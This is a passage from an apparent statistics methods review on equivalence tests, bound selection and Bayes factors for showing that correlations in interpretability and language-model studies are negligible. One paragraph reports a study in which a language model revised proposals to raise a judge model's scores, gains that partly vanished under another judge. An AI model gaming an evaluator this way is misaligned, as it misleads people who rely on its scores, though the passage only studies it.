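which is 0.17 for Mathewson's correlation with sound and 0.27 for the one with spelling. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, reports its null results in this way. It calculates the bounds from bootstrap intervals and says that they are not declarations of equivalence, because they come from the data and not from a prior judgement of what would matter. One replication with 33 observations could exclude only effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations, and the study says readers should treat it as inconclusive.

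Shieh objects that TOST is too strict in small samples, where it cannot pass, and proposes a test that uses the full 5% error rate. With 25 observations and Δ = 0.2, this test declares equivalence when the observed correlation is within 0.021 of zero. It has more power than TOST, but still passes only about 8% of the time if the true correlation is zero. It passes 5% of the time if the true correlation is 0.2, so a pass is only about 1.6 times as likely under a zero correlation as under one at the bound. A pass is therefore weak evidence for a negligible correlation, even though the error rate is correct. With about 200 observations or more, the two tests are practically the same at this bound.

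### Rank correlations and bootstrap intervals

Interpretability papers often report Spearman's rank correlation, for which the standard error 1/√(n − 3) is only a rough approximation. Statistical software usually tests a rank correlation with a formula that holds if the two quantities are independent, which is fine when independence is the null hypothesis. But in an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is a correlation of at least Δ, so the researcher needs a standard error that also holds when the quantities are dependent.

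In *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) derive a confidence interval for a rank correlation. They estimate σ², the variance of √n times the rank correlation, from the data. They then apply the Fisher transformation and use σ/[(1 − r²)√n] as the standard error, where r is the observed rank correlation. They note that the older approximations in common use assume jointly normal data and can be inaccurate, and that R's standard correlation function gives a confidence interval only for the ordinary correlation. Their method relies on large samples, so it is of little use with twelve models.

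Fisher's standard error for ordinary correlations has a similar weakness. Shah and Peters give an example of two uncorrelated but dependent variables, made by multiplying each of two independent normal variables by a third. When ρ is zero, the variance of r is roughly the average of x²y² divided by n, for x and y scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. That average is 1 for independent variables but 3 in this example, so the true standard error is about 1.7 times what Fisher's formula gives.

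The bootstrap avoids these formulas. The researcher draws n observations from the data with replacement, calculates the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. If the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results both lie between −Δ and Δ, the correlation passes the equivalence test. In Goertzen and Cribbie's simulations, this version had the most accurate error rates and slightly more power than the others.

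An ordinary bootstrap still treats related models as independent. A clustered bootstrap resamples whole model families, keeping every model in each family it draws. *One pool, many targets* (2026), a study of gene data, resamples its 24 experimental constructs in the same way and calls the wider result "the interval a generalising claim needs". Resampling families suits a claim about language models in general, including untested families.

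Clustered bootstraps need a fair number of clusters. Holmström and colleagues' comparison has only five families, which can form just 126 different resamples, and fewer than 4% of draws contain all five. Intervals from so few clusters tend to be too narrow.

### How understated standard errors produce false equivalence

An interval that is too narrow makes significance tests give false alarms. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (2026) simulated a standard test of whether a set of pairwise comparisons supports any ranking of the items. When the comparisons within each pair were slightly correlated, the true variance was 1.8 times what the test assumed, and false alarms rose from 5% to 59%. (That test combines many comparisons. For a single correlation, the same error would raise false alarms to about 14%.)

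In an equivalence test, the same mistake makes correlations look negligible when they are not. Suppose a researcher has 100 models from 20 families of five, with an intraclass correlation of 0.75. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4 times as large as the formula assumes, and the standard error is twice as large. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the researcher tests at Δ = 0.3, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is about 19% instead of 5%. These models carry about as much information as 25 independent ones, so with the correct standard error, no observed correlation would pass the test at Δ = 0.3.

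Relatedness is therefore a bigger problem for an equivalence test than for an ordinary null correlation, because correcting the standard error can turn a pass into a failure.

Mathewson's correlation with sound could fail in this way. With the same r, it would need at least 76 independent concepts to pass, and its 101 concepts may carry less information than that. They fall into eight semantic categories, which explain about a quarter of the variance in convergence, corresponding to an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.22. When both quantities cluster, the variance of r grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × ICC₁ × ICC₂, where m is the average cluster size, here about 12.6. An intraclass correlation of 0.13 in similarity of sound would reduce the effective sample size to 76.

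Treating pairs of concepts as independent observations can be even more misleading. Mathewson also compared how close two concepts are in the model with how many language families use a single word for both, and found a rank correlation of 0.13 across 5,050 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 90% interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.15, and the correlation would be both significant and equivalent to zero at Δ = 0.2. But the pairs come from the same 101 concepts, each of which appears in 100 pairs. If they carried only as much information as 101 independent observations, the interval would run from −0.04 to 0.29, and the correlation would be neither significant nor equivalent to zero.

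Researchers might want to check whether they can ignore model families. Treating a non-significant test for clustering as evidence that they can would repeat the original mistake. *Do I Even Need a Multilevel Model?* (2026) proposes an equivalence test instead, in which the null hypothesis is that clustering is at least as strong as a chosen bound. The researcher can ignore the clusters only if the upper end of the confidence interval lies below that bound. For Jeong's six pairs of models, the estimated intraclass correlation is 0.24, but the upper 95% limit is 0.78, so twelve models are too few to show that the pairing is unimportant.

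Unreliable measurements can also produce a false finding of equivalence, even when the standard error is correct. Suppose the true correlation between similarity and an attribute is 0.3, and both measurements have a reliability of 0.5. The correlation between the measurements is then 0.15. With enough models, the researcher will correctly conclude that the measured correlation is below 0.2, even though the true correlation is 0.3.

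*Making two action heads agree* (2026), a study of AI control policies, tests whether certain effects are within 2% of zero, a margin fixed in advance. It first divides each effect by the policy's capacity to show one, because any effect would look negligible in a policy whose capacity had collapsed to almost nothing. Similarly, a correlation may be near zero because the similarity score barely varies between models.

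### Several attributes at once

Universality claims usually concern more than one attribute. To claim that similarity depends negligibly on size, accuracy and architecture, a researcher has to pass an equivalence test for each. These tests need no correction for multiple testing, for the same reason that TOST needs none. If any of the correlations is not negligible, the researcher has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But requiring every test to pass lowers the power. If four independent tests each have 80% power, all four will pass only 41% of the time.

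A researcher who tests several attributes and reports whichever pass needs a correction. With four independent correlations exactly at the bound, the chance that at least one passes is up to 19%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For four tests, this means requiring p < 0.0125 or, equivalently, a 97.5% interval inside ±Δ.

Mathewson's regressions cover four attributes of the words: spelling similarity, sound similarity, length in characters, and the number of pieces the model splits a word into. None was significant. At Δ = 0.2, sound and length pass the equivalence test individually (p = 0.028 and 0.036), while spelling and the number of pieces fail (p = 0.18 and 0.47). The correlation with the number of pieces is about 0.19 in absolute value and could be as strong as 0.35. The data therefore don't support the claim that all four correlations are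 negligible. With the stricter threshold, none of the four passes individually.

Several attributes whose individual correlations with similarity are negligible may together explain a non-negligible share of its variance. If four attributes are uncorrelated with one another and each has a correlation of 0.19 with similarity, they jointly explain 4 × 0.19², or about 14%, of its variance. A single attribute with a correlation of 0.38 would explain the same amount.

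Attributes can also mask each other's associations with similarity. Suppose model size and the amount of training data have a correlation of 0.8, and regressing similarity on both gives standardised coefficients of −0.4 for size and 0.5 for data. The correlation between similarity and size is then −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, and with enough models it would pass an equivalence test at any bound. The semipartial correlation, which relates similarity to the part of size that cannot be predicted from data, is −0.4 × √(1 − 0.8²) = −0.24. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (Campbell, 2020) provides equivalence tests for regression coefficients and semipartial correlations. A researcher can use these to test whether size has a negligible association with similarity among models with the same amount of data, provided that size and data vary separately in enough of the sampled models.

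## Choosing how small a correlation counts as negligible

The outcome of an equivalence test depends on the bound as much as on the data. Of Mathewson's four null correlations, none passes at Δ = 0.1, two pass at 0.2, three at 0.3 and all four at 0.4. A researcher free to pick among these bounds could report anywhere from none to all four of the correlations as negligible, so the bound needs a justification that others can check.

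The proper justification is the smallest effect size of interest, the smallest effect that would matter for the question asked. If correlations weaker than 0.2 would leave the answer unchanged, then Δ should be 0.2. (A Bayesian analysis needs a similar judgement to set its region of practical equivalence.)

The universality hypothesis, as researchers usually state it, is that different networks learn the same features. It doesn't include a limit on how far similarity may vary with size before the claim fails. Lakens finds the same gap in most psychological theories, and argues that a theory can't be falsified unless it specifies which effects are too small to count. Without a stated limit, a defender of universality can dismiss any correlation as unimportant.

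### Grounds for a bound

The easiest bounds to find are conventional effect sizes. Psychologists often call correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 small, medium and large. Lakens notes that methodologists recommend these labels only as a last resort, but accepts them as a starting point when nothing better is available. However, these labels are set without regard to the question being studied. If similarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across models, a correlation of 0.3 with model size means that similarity changes by 0.03 over two standard deviations of size. If the standard deviation of the scores is 0.005, the change is 0.003, which might be too small to matter.

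A second option is to set the bound at the smallest effect the study could reliably test. Lakens suggests this for researchers who have no theoretical or practical grounds for choosing a bound, using the largest sample they are willing to collect. For an equivalence test with 80% power, twelve models give a bound of about 0.75. A correlation that large accounts for 56% of the variance in similarity, and hardly anyone would call it negligible. Lakens accepts this, and thinks a very wide bound at least makes it obvious how little a small study can rule out. He also says that a test using such a bound can't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone else.

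For replications, Lakens describes Uri Simonsohn's rule, which sets the bound at the effect that the original study had 33% power to detect. Kunz's correlation of 0.61 between grammatical similarity and accuracy came from 17 languages, which gave the study 33% power to detect a correlation of about 0.39. A replication with about 43 languages could test whether the true correlation is below 0.39. If so, Kunz's study was too small to detect the true correlation reliably, which would cast doubt on the original finding. But a correlation below the bound, such as 0.3, could still be important.

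Noise between training runs is a more natural yardstick for neural networks. Two copies of a model that differ only in their random starting point will get slightly different similarity scores. If a sixteenfold increase in size changes similarity by less than this noise, someone who works with a single trained model would struggle to notice the difference. But noise averages out over many models while a systematic trend does not, so a small trend may still matter. A noisier score also justifies a wider bound, which makes it easier to call a trend negligible when measurement is poor.

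The best basis for choosing the threshold is the practical consequences of a correlation that size. Drug regulators can treat differences of up to 20% as clinically unimportant because they have a view of what such a difference would do to patients. In interpretability, users of some tools can similarly say how much loss of performance they would accept.

### Deriving a bound from consequences

Suppose a company develops a safety tool on a model with 4 billion parameters and wants to use it on one with 64 billion. In earlier trials, the tool's success rate fell by one percentage point for every 0.01 drop in the similarity between a model and a fixed reference model. The company can accept a loss of two points, so it can tolerate a drop of 0.02.

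To turn this into a correlation, the company needs to know how much models vary. Suppose that similarity has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the models sampled, and that size has a standard deviation of two doublings. The step from 4 to 64 billion parameters is four doublings, or two standard deviations. On a straight-line fit, a change of k standard deviations in size goes with an expected change in similarity of

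r × (standard deviation of similarity) × k

Setting this equal to the tolerated change gives the bound:

Δ = 0.02 / (0.05 × 2) = 0.2

The bound depends on the intended use. If the company moved the tool from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with a trillion, model size would increase by about ten doublings, or five standard deviations. A correlation of 0.2 would then allow a change of 0.05, well above the 0.02 the company can tolerate. The bound for this use is therefore 0.02 / (0.05 × 5) = 0.08. An equivalence test with this bound would need more than 1,300 models, instead of 212, to have 80% power even if the true correlation were zero.

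Each input is also uncertain. If the company's trials only show that the tolerable change is between 0.01 and 0.03, then Δ for the original use is between 0.1 and 0.3. The company could test at both ends of that range, or only at 0.1, the stricter end, if a failure of the tool would be dangerous.

### Bounds on the slope

The company cares how much similarity changes with each doubling of size, which is the slope of the fitted line. Its tolerance of 0.02 over four doublings is a slope of 0.005 per doubling. The correlation equals the fitted slope multiplied by the standard deviation of size, measured in doublings, and divided by the standard deviation of similarity, so it changes with the models a researcher samples.

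The three samples in the table below have the same scatter around the line as the company's case. The middle column gives the correlation that a slope of 0.005 would produce. The last column shows how much similarity would change over four doublings if the correlation were 0.2.

| Standard deviation of size, in doublings | Correlation when the slope is 0.005 | Change over four doublings when r = 0.2 |
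|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

A researcher who samples models of similar sizes and tests at Δ = 0.2 could declare negligible a dependence nearly twice as large as the tool tolerates. One who samples a very wide range of sizes would be applying a standard twice as strict as necessary. Lakens describes the same problem for differences between group means. Two studies can find the same difference with the same confidence interval but reach different conclusions because the scores were more spread out in one of them. He advises researchers who want to avoid this to set their bounds in raw units.

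The researcher checks whether the 90% interval for the slope lies within the bound, between −0.005 and 0.005. For the eight invented models with r = 0.35, the slope is 0.0076 per doubling, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.024. Over four doublings, similarity could fall by up to 0.03 or rise by up to 0.09. Eight models therefore can't show that the tool would transfer safely, and the company can see this in units it understands.

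Slopes have two further advantages. First, random noise in the similarity score weakens the correlation but does not change the slope on average, so an unreliable score is less likely to make a real dependence look negligible. Noise in the measurement of the attribute still flattens the slope, however. Second, a wider range of model sizes makes the slope estimate more precise. If size has a standard deviation of two doublings, the researcher needs about 200 models for 80% power at a bound of 0.005, assuming the true slope is zero. With a standard deviation of four doublings, about 50 models are enough if the relation is linear over the whole range.

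Correlations remain useful when the units have no meaning outside one study. Researchers measure similarity in many ways, and a change of 0.02 in one score may not correspond to a change of 0.02 in another. Lakens gives this as a reason for psychologists to use standardised bounds. It is a weak reason when the claim is about how one score depends on model size, because parameter counts mean the same thing in every study.

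### How recent language-model studies set their bounds

Two studies from 2026 based their bounds on variation in their own measurements. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict a model's error on each token from a weighted sum of its internal activity. Each model's score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual error, after controlling for the model's confidence and the overall strength of the activity. Scores were about 0.1 in some models and above 0.2 in most others.

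The low scores might only have meant that a linear probe was too simple to find the signal. Carmichael therefore compared linear probes with small neural networks in ten models, using the same training settings for both, and declared the two kinds of probe equivalent within ±0.03. A model's score changed by at most 0.015 when Carmichael used its second- or third-best layer instead of its best, and the margin is twice that limit. The limit is a reasonable basis for the margin because a difference smaller than the effect of an arbitrary choice isn't worth much attention, but Carmichael doesn't explain the doubling. A better argument for the margin is that it is small compared with the gap of about 0.1 between the low-scoring and high-scoring models.

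The equivalence depended on the neural networks' settings. After Carmichael tuned them, the networks beat the linear probes by more than 0.03 in eight of eleven comparisons, and by as much as 0.067. Even so, none of the tuned networks brought a low-scoring model up to 0.21, the level Carmichael calls healthy, and the highest score was 0.172. This shortfall supports the paper's main conclusion better than the equivalence test does.

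The other study, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained models with five routing designs to test whether the route a token takes through the experts affects how well the model predicts text. They compared the prediction loss of all ten pairs of designs and found that five pairs were equivalent with a bound of 0.02 and all ten with a bound of 0.03. They concluded that routing design doesn't determine quality.

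The bound of 0.03 was only just wide enough, since the 90% interval for the two designs that differed most ran from −0.030 to −0.017. Ternovtsii and Bilak justify the bound with two comparisons. Two training runs of the same design differed by 0.013, and a standard router with about five times as many routing parameters beat the best of the five designs by 0.033. The first difference would support a bound of 0.02 just as well. The second is barely larger than the bound, so a difference of 0.030 counts as negligible while one of 0.033 counts as evidence that routing capacity matters. Both comparisons also come from the same experiments as the differences the bound is used to assess.

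Other results in the paper favour its conclusion. The intervals come from one training run of each design, but Ternovtsii and Bilak ran each design three times, and the designs' published averages differ by at most about 0.017. It is less clear whether such differences matter in practice. On three tests of reasoning and common sense, only one of nine comparisons passed an equivalence test with a bound of two percentage points. The design with the best loss in the main run did worst on two of the three tests. Models this small score close to chance on such tests, so these results are weak evidence either way.

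The other two studies report exclusion bounds instead of choosing a bound of their own. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. The score is the chance that a model signals a change more strongly in an altered run than in an unaltered one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 50%. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the score was 50.07%. Ferrara inverted the equivalence test to find the smallest margin at which it would pass, and reports that any advantage over guessing is below 0.15 percentage points.

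Ferrara says that with this method, the researcher doesn't have to choose the margin. It works well here because the bound is so tight that few people would dispute it. With only twelve models, the exclusion bound for a correlation is at least 0.50, and readers would still have to decide whether a correlation of that size is negligible.

A bound can also be tight because the measurement hardly varies. The pairs behind Ferrara's bound come from two of the eight models, and one of these gave the same answer in every usable run. Its score was therefore exactly 50%, with no variation to widen the interval. Yet the confidence it attached to its answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs, with a score of 64.7%. The bound therefore applies only to the models' yes-or-no answers, not to what other outputs might reveal. Ferrara did check that the test could detect an ability to report changes,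 using a model trained for the task, which correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a language model revised 40 research proposals to raise their scores from a judge, which was another language model. The study then correlated how much each proposal's score depended on the judge's version with how much of the proposal's improvement vanished under a different judge. The correlation was 0.156 (p = 0.34), with an exclusion bound of 0.412.

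A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 would matter for most purposes, so by the study's own standard this result is inconclusive. The study still describes the gains as "not threshold-linked" in one passage, though it also gives the bound there.

### The objection that bounds are arbitrary

One objection to equivalence tests is that researchers can choose whatever bound gives the answer they want. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, examine the extreme case, in which a researcher calculates a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.5, then sets the margin at ±0.51 and declares equivalence. This procedure leads to a declaration of equivalence every time, whatever the true value. In their simulations, the rate of false declarations rose from the intended 5% towards 100% as the margin depended more closely on the data.

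An exclusion bound uses almost the same calculation but supports a different claim. In at least 95% of repeated studies, the true effect would be smaller than the exclusion bound, so it is legitimate to say that the effect is smaller than 0.51, but a mistake to add that any effect smaller than 0.51 is negligible.

The most common reply to the objection is to fix the bound, or margin, before seeing the data, as the guidelines for clinical trials require. Campbell and Gustafson argue that the test's validity depends on the margin being independent of the data, and that fixing it in advance is only one way to ensure this. In one trial of inhaled insulin, the manufacturer failed to show that its product was better than the alternative and had set no margin for showing that it was no worse. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration applied the customary margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage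 points on a measure of long-term blood sugar. The 95% interval reached only 0.3, and the agency accepted the claim. Interpretability has no customary margins, so a researcher who picks one after seeing the data has much less to justify the choice.

A bound set in advance can still be too loose. Two trials of the anticoagulant ximelagatran met their preset margin, an absolute difference of two percentage points from warfarin in the rate of strokes and other clots. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration judged the margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because of possible liver damage. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that researchers are not the best people to set their own margins, because they have an incentive to publish. They suggest that an independent party, such as a journal's editor and reviewers, assess the margin before the study begins. For a claim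 that an interpretability tool will transfer between models, the tool's users could assess the margin.

Another reply is to report the result at several bounds, as Ternovtsii and Bilak did, so that readers could see that half of the pairs failed at 0.02. Testing several bounds doesn't raise the rate of false declarations, because a true correlation of 0.3 or more can be wrongly declared smaller than 0.1 only if it is also wrongly declared smaller than 0.3. But which bound is the narrowest to pass depends partly on luck. Campbell and Gustafson cite a result by Ng that if a researcher tests a very large number of bounds and reports the narrowest that passes, a second study of the same size will confirm it only about half the time.

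The chance is lower still when the first result was unusually close to zero. Mathewson's exclusion bound of 0.17 for sound is close to the smallest possible with 101 concepts. Even if the true correlation is exactly zero, a repeat test with another 101 concepts would confirm that bound only about 7% of the time.

Researchers who avoid equivalence tests still apply a threshold for what counts as negligible. Someone who reports "no significant correlation" from twelve models and treats size as irrelevant has ignored any observed correlation up to about 0.57. That threshold depends only on the number of models, not on how large a correlation would matter, and readers can't dispute it because it is never stated.

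The simplest reply is to publish the confidence interval and let readers apply their own bounds. Readers who think only correlations above 0.3 matter can call Mathewson's correlation with sound negligible, but the same interval doesn't rule out a correlation of 0.1 for readers who care about one that small. Campbell and Gustafson point out that this approach is less formal than a test, since readers have to judge whether the interval is narrow enough. A company deciding whether to use its tool on a larger model still has to choose a bound.

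## Bayesian measures of support for no correlation

An equivalence test limits how often researchers wrongly call a correlation negligible. It doesn't give the probability that a particular correlation is negligible, or measure how strongly the data support zero over other values. Bayesian methods can do both, but the researcher has to state how plausible different correlations were before the data were collected.

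A p-value can't provide evidence for a correlation of zero, and high power doesn't fully solve the problem. *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation* (Wagenmakers, Verhagen and Ly, 2015) illustrates this with two urns. One contains nine green balls and one blue, the other nine green and one orange. A researcher draws from one of them without knowing which, replaces the ball each time, and rejects the hypothesis that it is the first urn if an orange ball appears. With 22 draws, the test has 90% power. But if all 22 balls are green, the researcher has learned nothing about which urn it is, because green balls are equally common in both. To find out which hypothesis the data support, the researcher has to compare how probable the data are under each hypothesis.

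### Prior, posterior and Bayes factor

A prior distribution describes how plausible each value of ρ is before the researcher sees the data. The researcher multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data for each value of ρ, and rescales the result to a total of 1. This gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is after seeing the data. A common default is the flat prior, under which all correlations from −1 to 1 are equally plausible, so its density is 0.5 throughout that range.

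The Bayes factor for zero, written BF₀₁, is the probability of the data if ρ = 0 divided by their average probability under the alternative's prior for ρ. If it is 8, the data were eight times as likely under zero as under the alternative. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. Someone who thought zero and the alternative equally likely would now give zero a probability of 8/9, or 89%. Someone who had given zero a 10% chance would now give it 47%.

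This calculation treats ρ = 0 as a separate hypothesis with its own prior probability. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* explains that this is necessary to test any invariance or general law. A flat prior alone gives every exact value, including zero, a probability of zero, and no amount of data can change that.

### The Savage-Dickey ratio

For a correlation, the Bayes factor can be read off the prior and the posterior. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density at any value of ρ is

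p(ρ | data) = p(data | ρ) · p(ρ) / p(data)

where p(data) is the average of p(data | ρ) over the prior. Setting ρ to 0 and dividing both sides by the prior density gives

p(0 | data) / p(0) = p(data | ρ = 0) / p(data) = BF₀₁

The Bayes factor in favor of no correlation equals the Savage-Dickey ratio, the posterior density at zero divided by the prior density at zero, if both hypotheses use the same priors for the other parameters, such as the means and variances. The ratio is above 1 if the data have made a correlation of zero more plausible than it was under the prior.

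On Fisher's scale, the likelihood of ρ is proportional to exp[−(n − 3)(z − atanh ρ)²/2]. With a flat prior, the posterior has the same shape, so its density at zero is the curve's height at ρ = 0 divided by the area under the curve. For Mathewson's correlation between convergence and similar sound, the height is 0.996 and the area is 0.251, which gives a density of 3.97. Dividing by the prior density of 0.5 gives a Bayes factor of 7.9. The table shows the same calculation for Mathewson's correlation with spelling and for Jeong's correlation between model size and the position of the best layer. The last column uses the exact formula for jointly normal data instead of Fisher's approximation.

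| Correlation | r | n | p | Posterior density at zero | Bayes factor for zero | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sound | 0.009 | 101 | 0.93 | 3.97 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Similar spelling | 0.110 | 101 | 0.27 | 2.22 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Position of best layer | −0.48 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

None of the three correlations is significant, but they support zero to very different degrees. Halsey cites a convention in which a Bayes factor of 3 is moderate evidence and 10 is strong. By that standard, Mathewson's two correlations moderately support zero over the flat prior, while Jeong's supports neither hypothesis. Halsey also gives a formula for the strongest evidence against zero that a given p-value could provide under any reasonable prior. For p = 0.11, it is only about 1.5 to 1.

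With twelve models, no result could have given moderate support for a correlation of zero. Even an observed correlation of exactly zero would have produced a Bayes factor of only 2.8. Reaching 3, the threshold for moderate support, takes at least 14 models, and reaching 10 takes at least 157.

Like the earlier methods, these calculations assume independent observations. When Jeong's paired models are averaged, leaving six values (r = −0.77), the Bayes factor falls to about 0.5, or nearly 2 to 1 against zero correlation. Both figures for Jeong treat a rank correlation as an ordinary one. The method also tests only for linear relations.

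### How the prior affects the answer

A Bayes factor can favour zero correlation even when the observed correlation is statistically significant. Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed nine attempts to replicate a finding that lonely people take warmer baths and showers. In one attempt, with 494 participants, the correlation was 0.10 with p = 0.03, but the Bayes factor was 1.67 in favour of zero.

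This happens because the flat prior puts half its probability on correlations stronger than 0.5, positive or negative. An observed correlation of 0.10 in a large sample is very unlikely under any of those, which lowers the alternative's average likelihood even though the data would be likely if the correlation were weak. The same is true of Mathewson's correlation with spelling. The data favour zero by 4.4 to 1 over the flat prior, but they are about 1.2 times as likely if ρ = 0.2 as if ρ = 0. A Bayes factor based on a wide prior can therefore favour zero while a correlation large enough to matter remains entirely possible.

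Suppose a researcher expects any effect of spelling to be modest, and chooses a normal prior on Fisher's scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. This puts about 95% of the prior probability on correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. Pawel and colleagues provide a formula for normal priors. With prior standard deviation s and standard error σ = 1/√(n − 3), it is

BF₀₁ = √(1 + s²/σ²) · exp[−½(z²/σ² − z²/(σ² + s²))]

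The Bayes factor for spelling falls from 4.4 to about 1.0, and the one for sound falls from 8.0 to 1.4. Neither prior is wrong. With 101 concepts, the data can distinguish zero correlation from a hypothesis that predicts strong correlations, but not from one that predicts weak ones.

Critics conclude that researchers can get whatever answer they want by choosing the prior. Wagenmakers and colleagues reply that the prior is part of the hypothesis, so others can criticise an implausible one as they would any other assumption. They also recommend checking how the result changes under different priors. Such checks are useful only if the priors differ enough. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, a study of group decision-making, recalculates its Bayes factors for correlations with one wider and one narrower prior. Those two priors would give Bayes factors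 of 5.5 and 3.6 for Mathewson's correlation with spelling. The support for zero would therefore look robust, although a prior concentrated on weak correlations removes it.

Even default priors differ. *A default Bayesian hypothesis test for correlations and partial correlations* treats the correlation as a regression problem and puts the prior on the slope. Mulder, Pfadt and Wagenmakers (2025), in *A tutorial on Bayesian hypothesis testing of correlation coefficients*, prefer a flat prior on the correlation because the slope prior puts unrealistically high probability on correlations near −1 and 1. But their software applies the flat prior jointly to all the correlations in an analysis, so each added variable concentrates the prior for each correlation more tightly around zero. If Mathewson's convergence score and all four attributes were in one analysis, this narrower prior would lower the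 Bayes factor for spelling from 4.4 to roughly 2.7.

A researcher can also restrict the prior to one direction. The spelling explanation predicts a positive correlation, so a flat prior from 0 to 1 represents it better. The Bayes factor for zero is then 2.6 for spelling and 7.4 for sound. This restriction can mislead when the observed correlation has the opposite sign. Against an alternative that allows only positive correlations, Jeong's −0.48 gives a Bayes factor of about 6 for zero, because the result is unlikely if the correlation is zero but even less likely if it is positive.

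### Negligible instead of exactly zero

The Bayes factors so far have compared the alternative with a correlation of exactly zero, so with enough data they can reject zero even when the correlation is too weak to matter. In the earlier invented example with r = 0.08 and 2,000 observations, the Bayes factor is about 17 to 1 against zero, although the correlation is almost certainly weaker than 0.2. Pawel and colleagues found the same pattern in three of the 15 cancer biology effects they reanalysed. The samples were so large that the data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero, but the effects could still be negligible.

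A Bayesian can assess whether a correlation is negligible by defining a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), the range of values around zero treated as negligible. Its limits need the same justification as an equivalence bound. The psychologist John Kruschke's decision rule, described in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation*, compares the ROPE with the 95% highest density interval, which contains the 95% most credible values. The researcher accepts zero for practical purposes if the whole interval lies inside the ROPE, rejects zero if the whole interval lies outside it, and makes no decision if only part of the interval lies inside.

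With a flat prior and a region from −0.2 to 0.2, the rule leaves both of Mathewson's correlations undecided. The interval runs from −0.09 to 0.30 for spelling and from −0.18 to just over 0.20 for sound. The researcher could instead report the posterior probability that each correlation lies inside the region, which is 83% for spelling and about 96% for sound.

An interval-null Bayes factor compares the hypothesis that ρ lies inside the region with the hypothesis that it lies outside:

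BF = (posterior odds of inside to outside) / (prior odds of inside to outside)

*Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) shows how to calculate such Bayes factors from the posterior samples that standard Bayesian software produces. The flat prior puts 20% of its probability between −0.2 and 0.2, so the prior odds are 0.25. The posterior odds are about 22 for sound and 4.8 for spelling, which gives Bayes factors of about 90 and 19.

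A Bayes factor of 19 is conventionally strong evidence that the correlation with spelling is negligible. It is this high mainly because the flat prior gave a negligible correlation such a low probability. There is still a 17% probability that the correlation is stronger than 0.2, and it failed the equivalence test at that bound.

### The dispute over which method performs better

In *Decisions about equivalence* (2023), Maximilian Linde and colleagues simulated two-group comparisons to test how well TOST, the ROPE rule and the interval-null Bayes factor detect equivalence. They recommended the Bayes factor because the other two rarely led to a conclusion of equivalence in small samples, even when it was true.

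Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, suspected that the Bayes factor did better only because it used a more lenient standard. They repeated the simulations with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 scenarios, after adjusting the Bayesian methods to wrongly declare equivalence at a fixed rate when the true difference lay exactly at the bound. The Bayes factor and the ROPE rule then performed almost identically, whatever the width of the prior. A frequentist test that, like Shieh's, uses the full 5% error rate matched them, and only TOST remained weaker in small samples.

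The Bayes factor threshold had to be between 4 and 196, depending on the scenario, to keep false declarations at 5%. Linde and colleagues had themselves found false declaration rates above 60% in some scenarios with the usual thresholds of 3 and 10.

The same thing happens with correlations. Suppose the true correlation is exactly 0.2 and a researcher has 101 observations, a flat prior and a null region from −0.2 to 0.2. The interval-null Bayes factor exceeds 3 in about 59% of such studies and 10 in about 30%. Limiting this error to 5% would require a threshold of about 60. At that threshold, Mathewson's correlation with sound passes and the one with spelling fails, as they do under TOST.

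Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024) replied in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* that the calibrated results have little bearing on how researchers use these methods. They are right that researchers seldom calibrate a Bayes factor before comparing it with 3 or 10. But that makes the high error rates at those thresholds more concerning, since readers may think a Bayes factor above 10 gives more assurance than it does.

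The two sides also weigh errors differently. According to Campbell and Gustafson, Linde and colleagues seem to favour declaring equivalence about half the time when the true effect lies exactly at the bound, because this treats both kinds of error alike. A conventional equivalence test allows this only 5% of the time. A Bayesian who considers one error worse than the other can adjust the decision rule to reflect that. If wrongly calling a correlation negligible is five times as bad as wrongly withholding that verdict, the researcher should call it negligible only when the posterior odds that it is negligible exceed 5 to 1. The correlation with sound meets this standard, at 22 to 1, while the one with spelling narrowly fails, at 4.8 to 1.

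### Matching the method to the universality claim

A Bayes factor for a correlation of exactly zero suits a theory that predicts complete invariance, for example that model size makes no difference at all to similarity. Few researchers would defend such a theory literally for trained networks. If they think an exact zero is impossible, the Bayes factor only measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than the other, and *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that both can be wrong.

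Most claims that a property holds "regardless of size" are better read as claims that any dependence on size is too weak to matter. Researchers who want to limit how often they make such claims falsely can use TOST. Those who want to know how likely the claim is to be true, and can defend their prior, can use the posterior probability that the correlation lies in the region.

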